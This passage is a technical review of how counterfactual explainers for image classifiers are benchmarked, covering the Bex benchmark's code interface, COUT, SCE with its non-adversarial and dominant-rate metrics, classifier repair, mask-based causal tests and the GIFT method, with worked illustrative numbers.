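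The gap between the explainers and the baseline needs careful interpretation, though. Informed Search changes only the font, so it can average 3.63 only if several font changes to the same image count as separate explanations. An auditor would probably summarise all of them by saying that the classifier relies on the font.

DiVE's edits changed almost nothing but the font, while StylEx and Growing Spheres changed the character considerably and the other gradient methods changed nearly everything. DiVE's edits therefore show an auditor the planted shortcut most clearly, yet DiVE ranks fourth of six because it rarely finds a second font change that counts toward its score.

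Velázquez Dorta also finds that the explainers' S# scores hardly respond to the strength of the planted correlation, but his other results show that the explainers did respond to the resulting change in the classifier. When the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.95 with six fonts, the share of Informed Search's edits that flipped the classifier rose from 41 to 77 per cent, which confirms that the classifier was relying more on fonts. DiVE's share rose from 25 to 37 per cent, while DiCE's stayed at about 32. The share of trivial edits fell for all five explainers that made any. For xGEM, it fell from 12.5 to 6.5 per cent.

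Flip rates alone would also have given a misleading ranking. xGEM flipped the classifier more often than Informed Search in three of the four settings. With six fonts and the weaker correlation, xGEM succeeded in 71 per cent of cases and Informed Search in 41 per cent, but many of xGEM's flips were near-duplicates, and its S# was half that of Informed Search.

The thesis also gives a percentage of successful counterfactuals, which is not directly comparable with the flip rates. In that same setting, all of Informed Search's successes were flips, yet its success rate is 67.5 per cent and its flip rate is 40.6 per cent, so the two percentages must have different denominators.

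Some causal flips are doubtful successes. They make up 26 to 29 per cent of DiCE's successful edits and 17 to 22 per cent of StylEx's. In the thesis's examples, explainers produced them by altering an accent mark, merging two letters into a new one, or putting an accent on a consonant. The attributes still assign a correct label to such an image, even if a person would not recognise the character. An auditor should look at these images before treating them as evidence of a classifier mistake.

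### Running another explainer on the benchmark

The code is public, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which published the paper, gave the paper a reproducibility certification. *Bex* installs as a Python package and downloads its data and trained models on the first run. The default setting is ten correlated fonts with a correlation level of 0.95.

To test a new explainer, an auditor writes a class based on `ExplainerBase` with a function called `explain_batch`. For each batch of images, the function receives:

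- `latents`, the attribute codes of the originals
- `logits`, the classifier's raw scores for them
- `images`, the originals as pixels
- `classifier`, the network itself, so the explainer can compute gradients
- `generator`, the function g that turns a code into an image.

It has to return altered codes, not images. For b originals, n counterfactuals each and codes of length c, the result has the shape b × n × c. With a class named `MyExplainer`, the test takes four lines:

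```python
import bex
bench = bex.Benchmark(n_corr=6, corr_level=0.95)
bench.run(MyExplainer, num_explanations=10)
print(bench.summarize())
```

The last line prints a table of results for every explainer run so far, so Informed Search (`"IS"`) is worth running in the same session for comparison.

The documentation includes a dummy explainer that copies each code ten times and adds a random number. It draws that number only once per batch, so the ten counterfactuals for an image are identical and the image's S# can't exceed 1. This makes the explainer useful for checking that the score doesn't count duplicates.

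Diffusion explainers such as DiME or ACE do not fit this interface, because they edit images with their own generator. An auditor could train that generator on the benchmark's characters and use an attribute predictor to read the edited images. This brings back the predictor's errors, but they are much easier to measure than on faces. The program can draw thousands of pairs with known differences, so the auditor can measure the predictor's false-change and missed-change rates without hand labelling. A person would still need to check blurred or merged characters.

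### When the correct label should change too

*Bex* treats an edit as trivial if the classifier's label and the correct label change together, but a later method, *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), aims for exactly that result. *LeapFactual* distinguishes the boundary that a classifier has learned from the true boundary between the classes. Most explainers that search by optimisation stop soon after crossing the learned boundary, so an image that the classifier labels "6" may lack the features of a real 6. *LeapFactual* is designed to cross the true boundary as well.

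It does this by separating what makes an image a 6 from everything else about it, such as the handwriting style. Its flow-matching network v gives the velocity from random noise z₀ to an image's latent code z₁, given the class c that the classifier assigns to the image. Training minimises the average of

‖ v(t, z_t, c) − (z₁ − z₀) ‖²

where t runs from 0 to 1 and z_t is a point near the straight line between z₀ and z₁. Running the flow backwards with the original class removes the class information from the code. Running it forwards with the target class then adds the new class information, ideally with the same handwriting. The method needs only labels from the classifier and no gradients, so a human annotator can even take the classifier's place.

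Cao and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the backward step loses only the class information. A trained network may fall short of the optimum, and an auditor can check for this using images with known attributes. Morpho-MNIST, one of the datasets used to evaluate LeapFactual, is a version of the MNIST digits with tools that measure shape, including stroke thickness and slant. An auditor can measure a digit before and after the edit to see which aspects of its shape changed.

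Suppose an edit turns an 8 into a 6 and increases the slant from 5 to 20 degrees without changing the thickness. A 6 does not need to slant, so either the method failed to preserve the handwriting or the classifier associates slanted digits with 6. Slanting the original 8 by the same amount and running the classifier on it would help show which. Some changes in shape are expected, though. A 1 is normally narrower than a 0, so an edit between those digits has to change the width.

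LeapFactual and *Bex* reward opposite results. An edit that turns a genuine 8 into a genuine 6 counts as a success in LeapFactual but scores nothing in *Bex*. Cao and colleagues want to use such images as new training data, which requires correct labels. The images are less useful for an audit, because they show a typical 6 but not where the classifier gets 6s wrong. Cao and colleagues also consider the samples between the learned and true boundaries critical for improving a model. The classifier's prediction for those samples differs from the correct label, as it does after most of the edits that *Bex* counts.

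### Whether results on characters carry over to photographs

A printed character is a much easier subject than a portrait or a medical scan. It has seven attributes that the program can change independently, whereas age changes a person's skin, hair and face shape together. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that some evaluation metrics work on simple datasets but fail as the images become more complex. Explainers could fail in the same way. Kareem and colleagues also object that a single synthetic dataset covers too few decision boundaries.

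A good score on the benchmark is weak evidence that an explainer will work well on photographs, because it shows only that the explainer can search well in a convenient latent space with a generator someone else has provided. An explainer for chest X-rays also depends on its own generator, which might add or remove signs of disease for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

A bad score on the benchmark is a better guide to performance on real images than a good score is. Velázquez Dorta argues that an explainer that can't find useful and diverse explanations on such a simple dataset is very unlikely to find them on a real one. This is convincing when the search fails, since photographs only make the search harder. It is less convincing when the benchmark removed something the explainer depends on. StylEx, for example, normally trains its generator using information from the classifier, but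 the benchmark tested only its final step. An auditor who sees a low score should first check the explainer's settings and whether any of its parts are missing.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as failing. S# measures how many different explanations an explainer finds, but an audit may only need the explainer to reveal the main shortcut. In that case, the auditor can use the brute-force search to find images where changing the font alone flips the classifier, then count how often the explainer shows a font change that does so. If there are 200 such images and the explainer succeeds on 150, it has missed the shortcut in a quarter of them. A second classifier, trained on data without the correlation, serves as a control. If the explainer changes fonts just as often for that classifier, its font changes reveal little about either classifier.

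Velázquez Dorta also recommends testing on real images, for which he suggests a version of the score that counts classifier flips and removes duplicates but does not need the correct label. This version cannot distinguish a trivial edit from a revealing one, so of the two tests, only the synthetic one can show whether an explainer finds a shortcut.

An explainer that misses a planted shortcut can't be trusted by default. If it then finds no shortcut in an X-ray classifier, a hospital has little reason to conclude that the classifier uses none. The changes the explainer shows may still be correct, but the auditor has to confirm them by running the classifier on further images.

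## Testing whether the edit follows the classifier's decision boundary

A flipped prediction shows only how the classifier f labels one image, the counterfactual x′. A classifier that separates smiling from serious faces fairly well can still misclassify a few unusual images that lie among the smiling ones. An explainer that produces one of these images changes the decision without showing what usually changes it. An auditor can check for this by running f on images near x′ and on images between the original and x′, and by running a second classifier on x′.

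### Why a flip is weak evidence

For illustration, let t measure how far an edit has closed a smiling mouth, and let the classifier's score be positive for "smiling":

s(t) = 2 − 0.5t − 1.8 · exp(−(t − 1)² / 0.02)

The first two terms give the general trend, which reaches zero at t = 4. The last term adds a narrow dip around t = 1 that makes the score negative between about 0.94 and 1.06, after which it is positive again until t = 4. A search for the smallest edit that flips the classifier stops at about 0.94, where the smile is still broad.

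Every value of t in this example gives a realistic face, so using a generator would not prevent the mistake. Bender and colleagues warn about this kind of quirk along the data manifold, and most of the explainers they reviewed do not guard against it. A photograph can change in thousands of directions, so a search for the smallest edit has many chances to find such a quirk.

Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) apply the same idea to classifiers of graphs, such as molecules, in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*. One of their criteria is that most plausible inputs within a small distance δ of the counterfactual should also belong to the target class. They concede that this cannot always be tested directly. For images, an auditor can approximate the test by passing x′ through the unguided control with 20 different seeds and running f on the results. In the example, a shift of 0.1 returns an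 edit at t = 1 to "smiling" but does not change the class of an edit at t = 5. If most of the 20 images lose the target class, the auditor should look at them before concluding that the edit is at fault, because the generator may have redrawn the smile.

### Plotting the classifier's output along the edit

Another check is to apply the edit gradually and plot f's output at each stage. The simplest path blends the two images:

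x_t = (1 − t) · x + t · x′, with t from 0 to 1

Halfway between the original image and x′, a pixel blend of an open and a closed mouth looks like a double exposure, and the classifier's output for it may mean little. If the explainer works in latent space, the auditor can get a better path by decoding positions between the two latent codes. It also helps to continue slightly past x′, for instance to t = 1.2. If the decision returns to the original class there, x′ probably lies in a narrow region assigned to the other class.

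COUT, short for counterfactual transition and already used in the comparison of masks, reduces such a plot to one number. As Farid and colleagues define it,

COUT = AUPC(y′) − AUPC(y)

where AUPC is the area under the curve of f's output for one class during the transition from x to x′, y is the original class and y′ the target. Here are three illustrative edits for a classifier with two classes, with the probability of the target class at five equally spaced stages:

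| Edit | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | −0.65 |

For edit A, the area under the target curve is (0.05/2 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 0.95/2) / 4, or 0.7625. The area for the original class is the remaining 0.2375, and the difference between the two is 0.525. All three edits flip the classifier's prediction with the same final confidence. A high score means that a small part of the edit was enough to flip it.

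A negative COUT can mean that the classifier's prediction flipped only when nearly the whole edit was in place, which may be appropriate for a broad attribute such as age. Qiao and colleagues interpret DiME's negative COUT as a lack of confidence in the flip, but the score alone doesn't show this. Edit C also has a negative score, and the classifier ends at 0.95.

Published COUT values differ too much between papers to be compared safely. For smiles on CelebA-HQ, Jeanneret and colleagues report 0.65 for DiME and 0.55 to 0.59 for ACE, which puts DiME ahead. Qiao and colleagues report −0.28 for DiME and 0.24 for ACE, which reverses the order, although both papers used published classifier weights. For ACE's edits between zebras and sorrel horses, Jeanneret and colleagues report −0.45 or −0.25, depending on the distance penalty, while Qiao and colleagues report 0.10.

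COUT also can't distinguish an adversarial change from a meaningful one, because every value on the curve comes from f. A small patch that exploits a quirk of f would flip its prediction early and get an excellent score. An auditor needs a classifier without that quirk to detect it.

### Three criteria for an explanation

Bender and colleagues built the most thorough published test of this kind. They took three of the requirements that Swartout and Moore wrote in 1993 for expert systems, the rule-based programs of the time, and adapted them to visual counterfactuals.

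Fidelity requires that the edit be plausible and strongly change the output of the classifier f, so that it crosses the decision boundary robustly. Understandability requires that the edit change only a few attributes, so that a person can take in the difference. Sufficiency requires enough information to act on, which the researchers take to mean several different counterfactuals for the same image. If a classifier relies on both hair colour and beards, a single edit may show only one of them.

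### How SCE searches

The same paper introduces the smooth counterfactual explorer, or SCE. It differs from ACE and DiME mainly in the gradient it follows. Before searching, SCE trains a surrogate f̂, a copy of f whose output varies more smoothly. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, adapt the method to large pretrained image generators and write the training objective as the average over images of

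KL(f̂(x) ‖ f(x)) + λ₁ · L_MixUp + λ₂ · L_LS + λ₃ · L_Adv

The KL term penalises differences between the two networks' outputs. MixUp trains the copy on blends of two images, so that its output changes evenly between them. Label smoothing (LS) discourages extreme confidence, and adversarial training (Adv) makes the gradient less sensitive to small adversarial changes in the image.

Smoothing would remove the dip in the earlier example. The average of s(t) between 0.5 and 1.5 is about 1.05, well above zero, so a search on the smoothed score would continue towards t = 4.

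For each image, SCE then repeats these steps:

1. Add noise to the current image, denoise it with a diffusion model, and move the image along the gradient of f̂ computed through the denoising.
2. Block changes in directions that an earlier counterfactual for this image already used.
3. Restore original pixels with RePaint, which ACE does only once, at the end.
4. Stop when the output of f itself, not f̂, passes a threshold.

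The blocking in step 2 produces different explanations. If the first counterfactual removed a bow tie, the second has to leave the bow tie unchanged and might remove a hat instead. SCE usually finds only one or two counterfactuals per image, because few classifiers have decision boundaries that an image can cross in more than two distinct ways.

### Four kinds of test images

Bender and colleagues compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME. Most of the classifiers were ResNet-18s, and one was a vision transformer, ViT-16B.

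| Images | Correct cue | Planted shortcut | Source of the attribute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | smile or blond hair | none | 40 outputs of a network trained on CelebA |
| CelebA with a tag | smile | a copyright-style tag in the bottom right corner | known position of the tag |
| Square | brightness of a small square | brightness of the background | exact, since a program draws the images |
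| Camelyon17 tissue samples | malignant or benign | the hospital that supplied the sample | a predictor trained on data without the shortcut |

The tag hardly varies in appearance or position, so a network learns it easily. In Square, the only other settings are the horizontal and vertical position of the square. The researchers made the shortcut the larger of the two features because they suspected that penalties for changing many pixels might bias explainers towards small features. Camelyon17 is the most realistic of the shortcut tests. In the subset they used, malignant samples came from one hospital and benign samples from another, so a classifier could learn to tell the hospitals apart without learning to detect cancer.

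### The formulas

The non-adversarial rate, NA, uses a second classifier distilled from f with different starting weights:

NA = (flips that also change the second classifier's decision) / (all flips)

Distilling the second classifier from f has an advantage over training it on the original labels. If f relies on the tag, a copy of f should learn to rely on it too, so an edit that correctly exposes the tag still passes the test. The same edit would fail with a separately trained classifier that lacks the shortcut.

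The dominant rate, DR, checks whether the edits show the feature that matters most to the classifier:

DR = R_actual / R_true

R_true is how often the dominant feature outweighs its competitor, and R_actual is how often the counterfactuals change the dominant feature. DR is R_actual divided by R_true, so it can exceed 100 per cent, and a higher value is not always better. For example, if the background dominates in 90 per cent of images and changes in 93.5 per cent of counterfactuals, DR is 103.9 per cent.

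For diversity, the explainer produces two counterfactuals for each image. With Δ₁ and Δ₂ for their attribute changes,

diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

Two edits that change the same attributes in the same proportions score 0, and two edits that change unrelated attributes score 1. Two edits full of unrelated random changes would also score close to 1, so the measure can reward noise. Jeanneret and colleagues encountered this problem with a perceptual measure of diversity, on which DiME scored 0.213 and ACE scored 0.110. They attribute part of DiME's lead to changes in regions, such as the background, that should have stayed the same.

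The last measure, gain, is how much the explanations help to repair the classifier:

gain = (Acc_after − Acc_before) / Err_before

Both accuracies are measured on test images without the shortcut. Err_before is the error rate before the repair, which is described below. For sparsity, the paper uses the formula from the section on attributes.

### What the numbers show

All values in the table are percentages. The "carried over" column is the flip rate multiplied by NA, which gives the share of all attempts that flipped both f and its copy. The other columns are the published results.

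| Test | Explainer | Flip rate | NA | Carried over | DR | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | ACE | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | – | 78.9 | 19.2 | – |
| | DiME | 100.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 | – | 73.0 | 42.4 | – |
| | FastDiME | 100.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | – | 70.7 | 38.8 | – |
| | SCE | 81.0 | 92.6 | 75.0 | – | 76.3 | 72.9 | – |
| Blond | ACE | 51.0 | 80.4 | 41.0 | – | 75.8 | 46.6 | – |
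| | DiME | 92.0 | 64.1 | 59.0 | – | 72.3 | 51.9 | – |
| | FastDiME | 75.0 | 52.3 | 39.2 | – | 72.2 | 39.2 | – |
| | SCE | 91.0 | 97.8 | 89.0 | – | 79.3 | 75.5 | – |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 19.0 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 74.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.5 | 86.6 | 7.85 | 0.1 | 8.25 |
| | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.7 | 72.5 | 30.9 | 69.6 |
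| Smile with tag, ViT-16B | ACE | 59.0 | 54.6 | 32.2 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 0.5 | 16.0 |
| | DiME | 90.0 | 15.6 | 14.0 | 87.5 | 5.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| | FastDiME | 75.0 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 91.7 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| | SCE | 66.5 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 22.7 | 30.9 |
| Square | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 3.4 | 36.7 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 8.8 | 7.38 | 87.9 | 1.6 | −3.3 |
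| | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 55.0 | 18.6 | 7.0 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 41.5 | 2.1 | 45.9 | 8.3 | −3.8 |
| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 46.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 53.0 | 64.8 | 58.0 | 33.6 | 22.0 |

On the tagged smiles with ResNet-18, DiME flips f in 88.5 per cent of attempts and SCE in 94.0 per cent. An auditor who checked only this flip rate would see a gap of 5.5 percentage points, but the gap is about 83 points when the edit must also flip the copy. Out of 1,000 attempts, DiME would flip both f and the copy in only about 110, while SCE would flip both in 940.

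The actual sample was probably smaller, because the percentages for this test fit 200 attempts. That would give DiME 177 flips, 22 of which carried over. With so few images, the true NA could be anywhere from about 8 to 18 per cent, but DiME would still be far behind even at 18 per cent.

On Camelyon17, DiME flips 93.0 per cent of the images, with a dominant rate of 2.1 per cent. Since R_true can't exceed 100 per cent, at most about 20 of every 930 flips changed the dominant feature, yet about 415 carried over to the copy. An edit can therefore cross a boundary that two classifiers share and still show a minor cue. A pathologist who looked at these images would be unlikely to notice what the classifier mainly relied on.

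Square shows what can go wrong with a score that covers only successes. ACE has the best NA of the four explainers there, a perfect 100 per cent, but it flips only 3.4 per cent of the images. Per 1,000 attempts, ACE gives 34 usable edits and SCE gives 961. When all attempts count, ACE drops from first place to last. Bechtoldt and Bender have since added a measure that closes this gap, the non-adversarial flip rate:

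NAFR = (1/N) · (number of attempts that put both f and the second classifier in the target class)

They describe an explainer with a high NA and a low NAFR as faithful but insufficient. Sufficiency here means coverage of the dataset, not variety for a single image as in the 2025 paper. The "carried over" column gives the same quantity for these image tests.

Counting this way also changes SCE's results. On ordinary smiles, SCE has the second-best NA but the lowest share of attempts carried over, at 75.0 per cent compared with 97.0 for ACE. On Camelyon17, all its flips carry over, but it finds no flip for 47 per cent of the images. Bender and colleagues write that SCE ranks first on NA in five of the six tests. In their table, ACE ranks first in two, so five is correct only if ACE's result on Square is excluded because of its low flip rate.

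They also call SCE's performance fairly stable across types of classifier. Its rank among the four explainers is stable, but with the vision transformer its NA falls from 100 to 63.9 per cent and its gain from 69.6 to 30.9.

As in the section on attributes, comparisons of sparsity scores need caution because the tests use different numbers of attributes. Camelyon17 has only two, tissue type and hospital, so DiME's score of 45.9 means that the smaller change was on average a little over half the size of the larger. The scores above 70 for ordinary faces are based on 40 attributes.

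Bender and colleagues also removed the parts of SCE one at a time on Square. Without smoothing, the flip rate dropped from 100 to 2 per cent. They say the other explainers get stuck on plateaus, where f's output hardly changes and its gradient gives no direction, so smoothing seems to help SCE reach the boundary as well as cross it in a sensible place. Without the generator, NA fell from 96.1 to 41.4 per cent. Removing the penalty and masks that keep edits sparse lowered DR to 25.8 per cent, the opposite of the bias towards small features that the researchers had suspected. Blocking repeated directions mattered least for the repair, since removing it lowered gain only from 93.4 to 89.9 per cent, although diversity fell from 95.5 to 7.4 per cent.

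### What a failed transfer can mean

A flip that doesn't carry over to a copy still shows how f behaves, and if a hospital uses f, a quirk in its weights can affect patients. Jeanneret and colleagues show that a weakness found through edits can also affect new photographs. ACE's edits suggested that one classifier mistook high cheekbones for a smile. The researchers photographed a person with high cheekbones who was not smiling, and the classifier predicted "smiling". Red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. They call this a realistic adversarial feature, although a test on one person can't show how common the weakness is.

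A meaningful edit can also fail to transfer because the copy weights the cues differently. Suppose f outputs "smiling" when 1.0 × tag + 0.8 × smile is above 1.1, and the copy does so when 1.2 × tag + 0.6 × smile is above 1.1. A smiling face with a tag scores 1.8 on both.

| Edit | Score of f | Score of the copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the smile | 1.0 | 1.2 | only f flips |
| Remove the tag | 0.8 | 0.6 | both flip |

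Removing the smile is a visible change that f responds to, but NA counts it as a failure of the explainer. The two networks disagree only about faces that have a tag and no smile. When tag and smile nearly always occur together in the training images, distillation has few such faces with which to correct the disagreement. This could explain some of DiME's failures on the tagged smiles, but we can't tell how many from the published rates.

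A third possibility is that the edit stopped too early. The copy's boundary is never in exactly the same place as that of f, so if an explainer stops as soon as f reaches 51 per cent confidence, even a sensible edit may fall just short of the copy's boundary. SCE stops at a set threshold, while ACE typically runs for a fixed number of steps, so a comparison is fair only between edits with similar confidence.

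To separate these causes, an auditor can distil three or more copies of f with different starting weights, ideally including one with a different architecture, and measure how often they agree with f on real photographs that f classifies with about the same confidence as the counterfactuals. Suppose an audit of 200 attempts produces 160 flips, and all three copies accept 96 of the flips, or 60 per cent, but agree with f on 92 per cent of the matched photographs. The 32-point gap would be a sign of irregularities in f's boundary, or of cues that the copies didn't learn. If the copies had agreed with f on only 62 per cent of the photographs, the 60 per cent acceptance rate would be no cause for concern.

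The auditor should list the 64 rejected flips separately. If many of them show the same odd change, such as a darker corner of the image, the auditor may have found a weakness specific to f. If every rejected edit is different and nearly invisible, the edits are more likely to be adversarial changes.

An edit can also pass the test without being meaningful, because adversarial changes sometimes transfer between networks. In the comparison by Hvilshøj and colleagues, most of the faint gradient edits to portraits transferred.

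### Whether the test favours SCE

SCE searches on a distilled copy of f, and the non-adversarial rate is measured on another distilled copy. Because SCE stops only when f itself flips, its edits have usually flipped both f and a distilled copy before the test, while edits from ACE and DiME have flipped only f. If distilled copies tend to learn the same easy features of f and lose the same unusual ones, SCE would have an advantage on this measure whether or not its edits explain f any better. This is an inference from the design, and Bender and colleagues don't report testing it.

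An experiment by Zeid and Bender is consistent with this concern but doesn't settle it. On the blond-hair task, their explainer had an NA of 44.4 per cent when it followed f's gradient and 86.7 per cent when it followed the distilled copy's. Smoothing may have led the search past the dips to the real boundary, or it may have made the edits suit the kind of network that scores them. Scoring the same edits on a network not distilled from f would help separate the two explanations.

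Some results are evidence against a large bias. ACE doesn't use a surrogate, yet it beats SCE on ordinary smiles, with an NA of 98.0 per cent against 92.6. Gain doesn't depend on the second classifier, and SCE has the highest gain in all four tests that measure it. SCE's advantage is much weaker on the dominant rate, where FastDiME scores higher on the tagged smiles with ResNet-18 and is only 0.3 points behind on Camelyon17.

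The researchers were also evaluating their own method, and the rival methods' results can depend heavily on their settings. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME on CelebA-HQ with its default settings, it flipped 41 per cent of the images. After they increased the weight on the classifier's loss, it flipped 97 per cent. An explainer that flips 3.4 per cent of the images in Square may only need different settings for that dataset.

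No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison as of October 2026. The follow-up papers, including those by Zeid and Bender, Bechtoldt and Bender, and Bender and Morik, share an author with the original. The closest thing to a replication, Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), also shares an author. It compares ways of repairing classifiers that rely on shortcuts, with few training images and very strong spurious correlations. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the repair procedure behind the gain measure, improved the classifiers most consistently. This supports using counterfactuals for repair, but a comparison of repair methods can't confirm that SCE is better than ACE or DiME.

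### Repairing a classifier with a perfect user

In each round of CFKD, the explainer edits training images until f's prediction flips, and a user examines the results and proposes corrected training data. Suppose the explainer removes the tag from a smiling face in the tagged set and f switches to "not smiling". The user reports that the person is still smiling, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with the label "smiling". Retraining on enough such images should weaken f's reliance on the tag. If the explainer removes the smile instead, f's new prediction is right and the user has nothing to correct.

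In Bender and colleagues' test, a program that knows all the right answers takes the place of the user. On the tagged smiles with ResNet-18, the gain was 69.6 per cent for SCE, 37.8 for ACE, 8.25 for FastDiME and 3.0 for DiME. If the classifier had started at 70 per cent accuracy on untagged images, SCE's edits would have raised it to about 90.9 per cent, ACE's to 81.3 and DiME's to 70.9. But on Camelyon17, DiME's gain was −3.8 per cent, so the retrained classifier made slightly more errors than before.

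A simulated user makes the experiment repeatable, and Bender and colleagues argue that it also avoids a common flaw in human studies, where people may prefer the explanation they already expected. But the program never overlooks a change or misjudges a label, so gain measures how much useful information the edits contain for someone who can read them perfectly. The researchers note that ACE's counterfactuals are often hard to distinguish from the originals. A person who can't see what changed can't name the shortcut, and may not realise there is one. ACE's 37.8 per cent could therefore be much lower with real users, and SCE's result could fall too.

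## Testing which part of the edit caused the decision to change

A difference map shows where an image changed, and an attribute predictor can name the changes, but neither shows which changes caused the decision to flip. To find out, the auditor runs f on new images that contain only some of the changes. The auditor can apply only one part of the edit to the original image, or undo one part of the finished edit. These two tests can give different answers, so an audit needs both.

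### Undoing and recombining the parts

The auditor divides the edit into parts, such as the mouth, the hair and the background, and draws a mask for each. With m_k equal to 1 inside part k and 0 elsewhere, the image that contains a chosen set S of parts is

x_S = x + Σ over k in S of m_k · (x′ − x)

The masks must not overlap, and together they must cover every changed pixel. Applying all the parts then gives exactly x′.

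The illustrative numbers below continue the smiling portrait example and give f's probability for "not smiling" after each combination. The decision flips at 0.5.

| Parts applied | Probability of "not smiling" | Flip? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | no |
| Mouth | 0.42 | no |
| Hair | 0.15 | no |
| Background | 0.30 | no |
| Mouth and hair | 0.47 | no |
| Mouth and background | 0.78 | yes |
| Hair and background | 0.36 | no |
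| All three | 0.83 | yes |

No single part of the edit flips the classifier's decision. Undoing one part at a time shows which parts the flip depends on. The probability is 0.36 without the mouth change and 0.47 without the background change, so the flip depends on both. It is still 0.78 without the hair change, so the flip doesn't depend on the hair, which is a passenger change. An auditor who tested only single parts might name the mouth as the main cause and miss the role of the background.

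The flip needs both parts, but f may just be adding up evidence from the two, neither of which is enough to cross 0.5 alone. Editing only the mouth raises the original probability of 0.10 by 0.32, and editing only the background raises it by 0.20. Adding these effects predicts 0.62 for the pair, well below the actual 0.78. However, probabilities are a poor scale for adding effects. Adding them on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), predicts a probability of 0.74, which removes most of the apparent interaction.

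The hair edit raises the probability by 0.05 or 0.06 in every combination, so the classifier does respond to it. With a threshold of 0.8, the decision would not have flipped without it. The audit report should therefore give the probabilities as well as the flips.

Undoing parts of the edit can also mislead. Suppose editing the mouth alone gave a score of 0.70, editing the background alone gave 0.65, and editing both gave 0.90. Undoing either edit would leave the decision flipped, so neither would seem to matter, although each is enough to flip it on its own.

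Testing every combination of k parts takes 2^k images, which is 8 for three parts and 1,024 for ten. A method that needs fewer images is to undo the part whose removal lowers the probability of the new decision least, keep it undone, and repeat until undoing any remaining part would change the decision back. For ten parts, this takes at most 55 images. It finds one set of parts that is enough to change the decision, but there may be others.

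Pasting regions together can create visible seams that f may respond to. Softening the mask edges helps. The auditor can also paste in the same regions from the unguided control, which creates similar seams without the classifier's influence. If that image changes the probability as much as the real edit does, the test provides little evidence about the effect of the region's content.

Some changes, such as age or lighting, affect the whole image, so no mask can separate them. To test these, the auditor needs an editor that can change a named attribute.

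### From single edits to a rule about the classifier

Even a complete table of combinations covers only one image. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, describe how to turn many counterfactuals into a general statement about a classifier and then test that statement on other images. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later published a revised version of *GIFT*. The method has four stages:

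1. An explainer makes counterfactuals for many images, about 100 in one experiment.
2. A captioning model describes how each counterfactual differs from its original.
3. A large language model receives all the captions, with the direction of each flip, and proposes hypotheses such as "class 1 contains a red object". The prompt calls the classes 0 and 1, so the model can't guess the rule from their names.
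4. An image editor adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it, and the classifier labels the results.

Editing is slow, so a cheaper filter comes first. A model that answers questions about images reports whether each image contains the concept c. The filter then computes the directed information

DI = I(c; y) / H(c)

where y is the classifier's decision, H(c) is the uncertainty about whether the concept is present, and I(c; y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the decision is known. A high DI shows only a correlation. For faces and driving scenes, the researchers edited images only for concepts with a DI of at least 15 per cent.

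The main effect measure is the causal concept effect, or CaCE. With f(x) equal to 1 or 0, and with x + c and x − c for the image after adding or removing the concept,

CaCE = (1/N) · [ Σ over images without c of (f(x + c) − f(x)) + Σ over images with c of (f(x) − f(x − c)) ]

A second measure, PNS (the probability that the concept is a necessary and sufficient cause), is the share of images whose decision changes in the expected direction. CaCE equals PNS minus the share whose decision changes in the opposite direction. For example, in a classifier of old and young faces, glasses had a PNS of 16.0 per cent and a CaCE of 11.5 per cent, so of the decisions on the 200 test images, 32 changed as expected and 9 changed the other way.

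The table gives a selection of the published results, in per cent.

| Classifier | Concept edited | CaCE | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red metal object (ResNet-34) | red object | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| | metal object | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| | red metal object | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Old or young face | receding hairline | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| | glasses | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| | glasses and hairline | 24.6 | 25.4 |
| | glasses, wrinkles on forehead and around eyes | 26.8 | 28.9 |
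| Car cannot turn right | dense traffic | 51 | 53 |
| | dense traffic in the left lane | 45 | 47 |
| | dense traffic close to the car | 27 | 29 |

The first classifier comes from a test on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. Zablocki and colleagues trained twelve classifiers, two for each of six rules, so they knew the right answers. GIFT ranked the true rule first for eleven of them. The exception was the red-metal classifier in the table, for which the language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" but not the combination. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the true rule got the highest score.

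Comparing the two images in each pair was essential. When the researchers replaced the captions describing the differences with a separate caption for each image, the language model proposed the correct rule for only four of the twelve classifiers.

The scores can rank hypotheses about one classifier, but they do not show how complete a rule is. "Metal object" had a CaCE of 24.2 per cent for a classifier trained on that rule, while the incomplete rule "yellow object" had 38.4 per cent for a classifier trained on yellow rubber objects. Some rankings were also close. For another metal-object classifier, the true rule scored 37.4 per cent and "red metal object" scored 36.4 per cent, a difference of about two images in 200.

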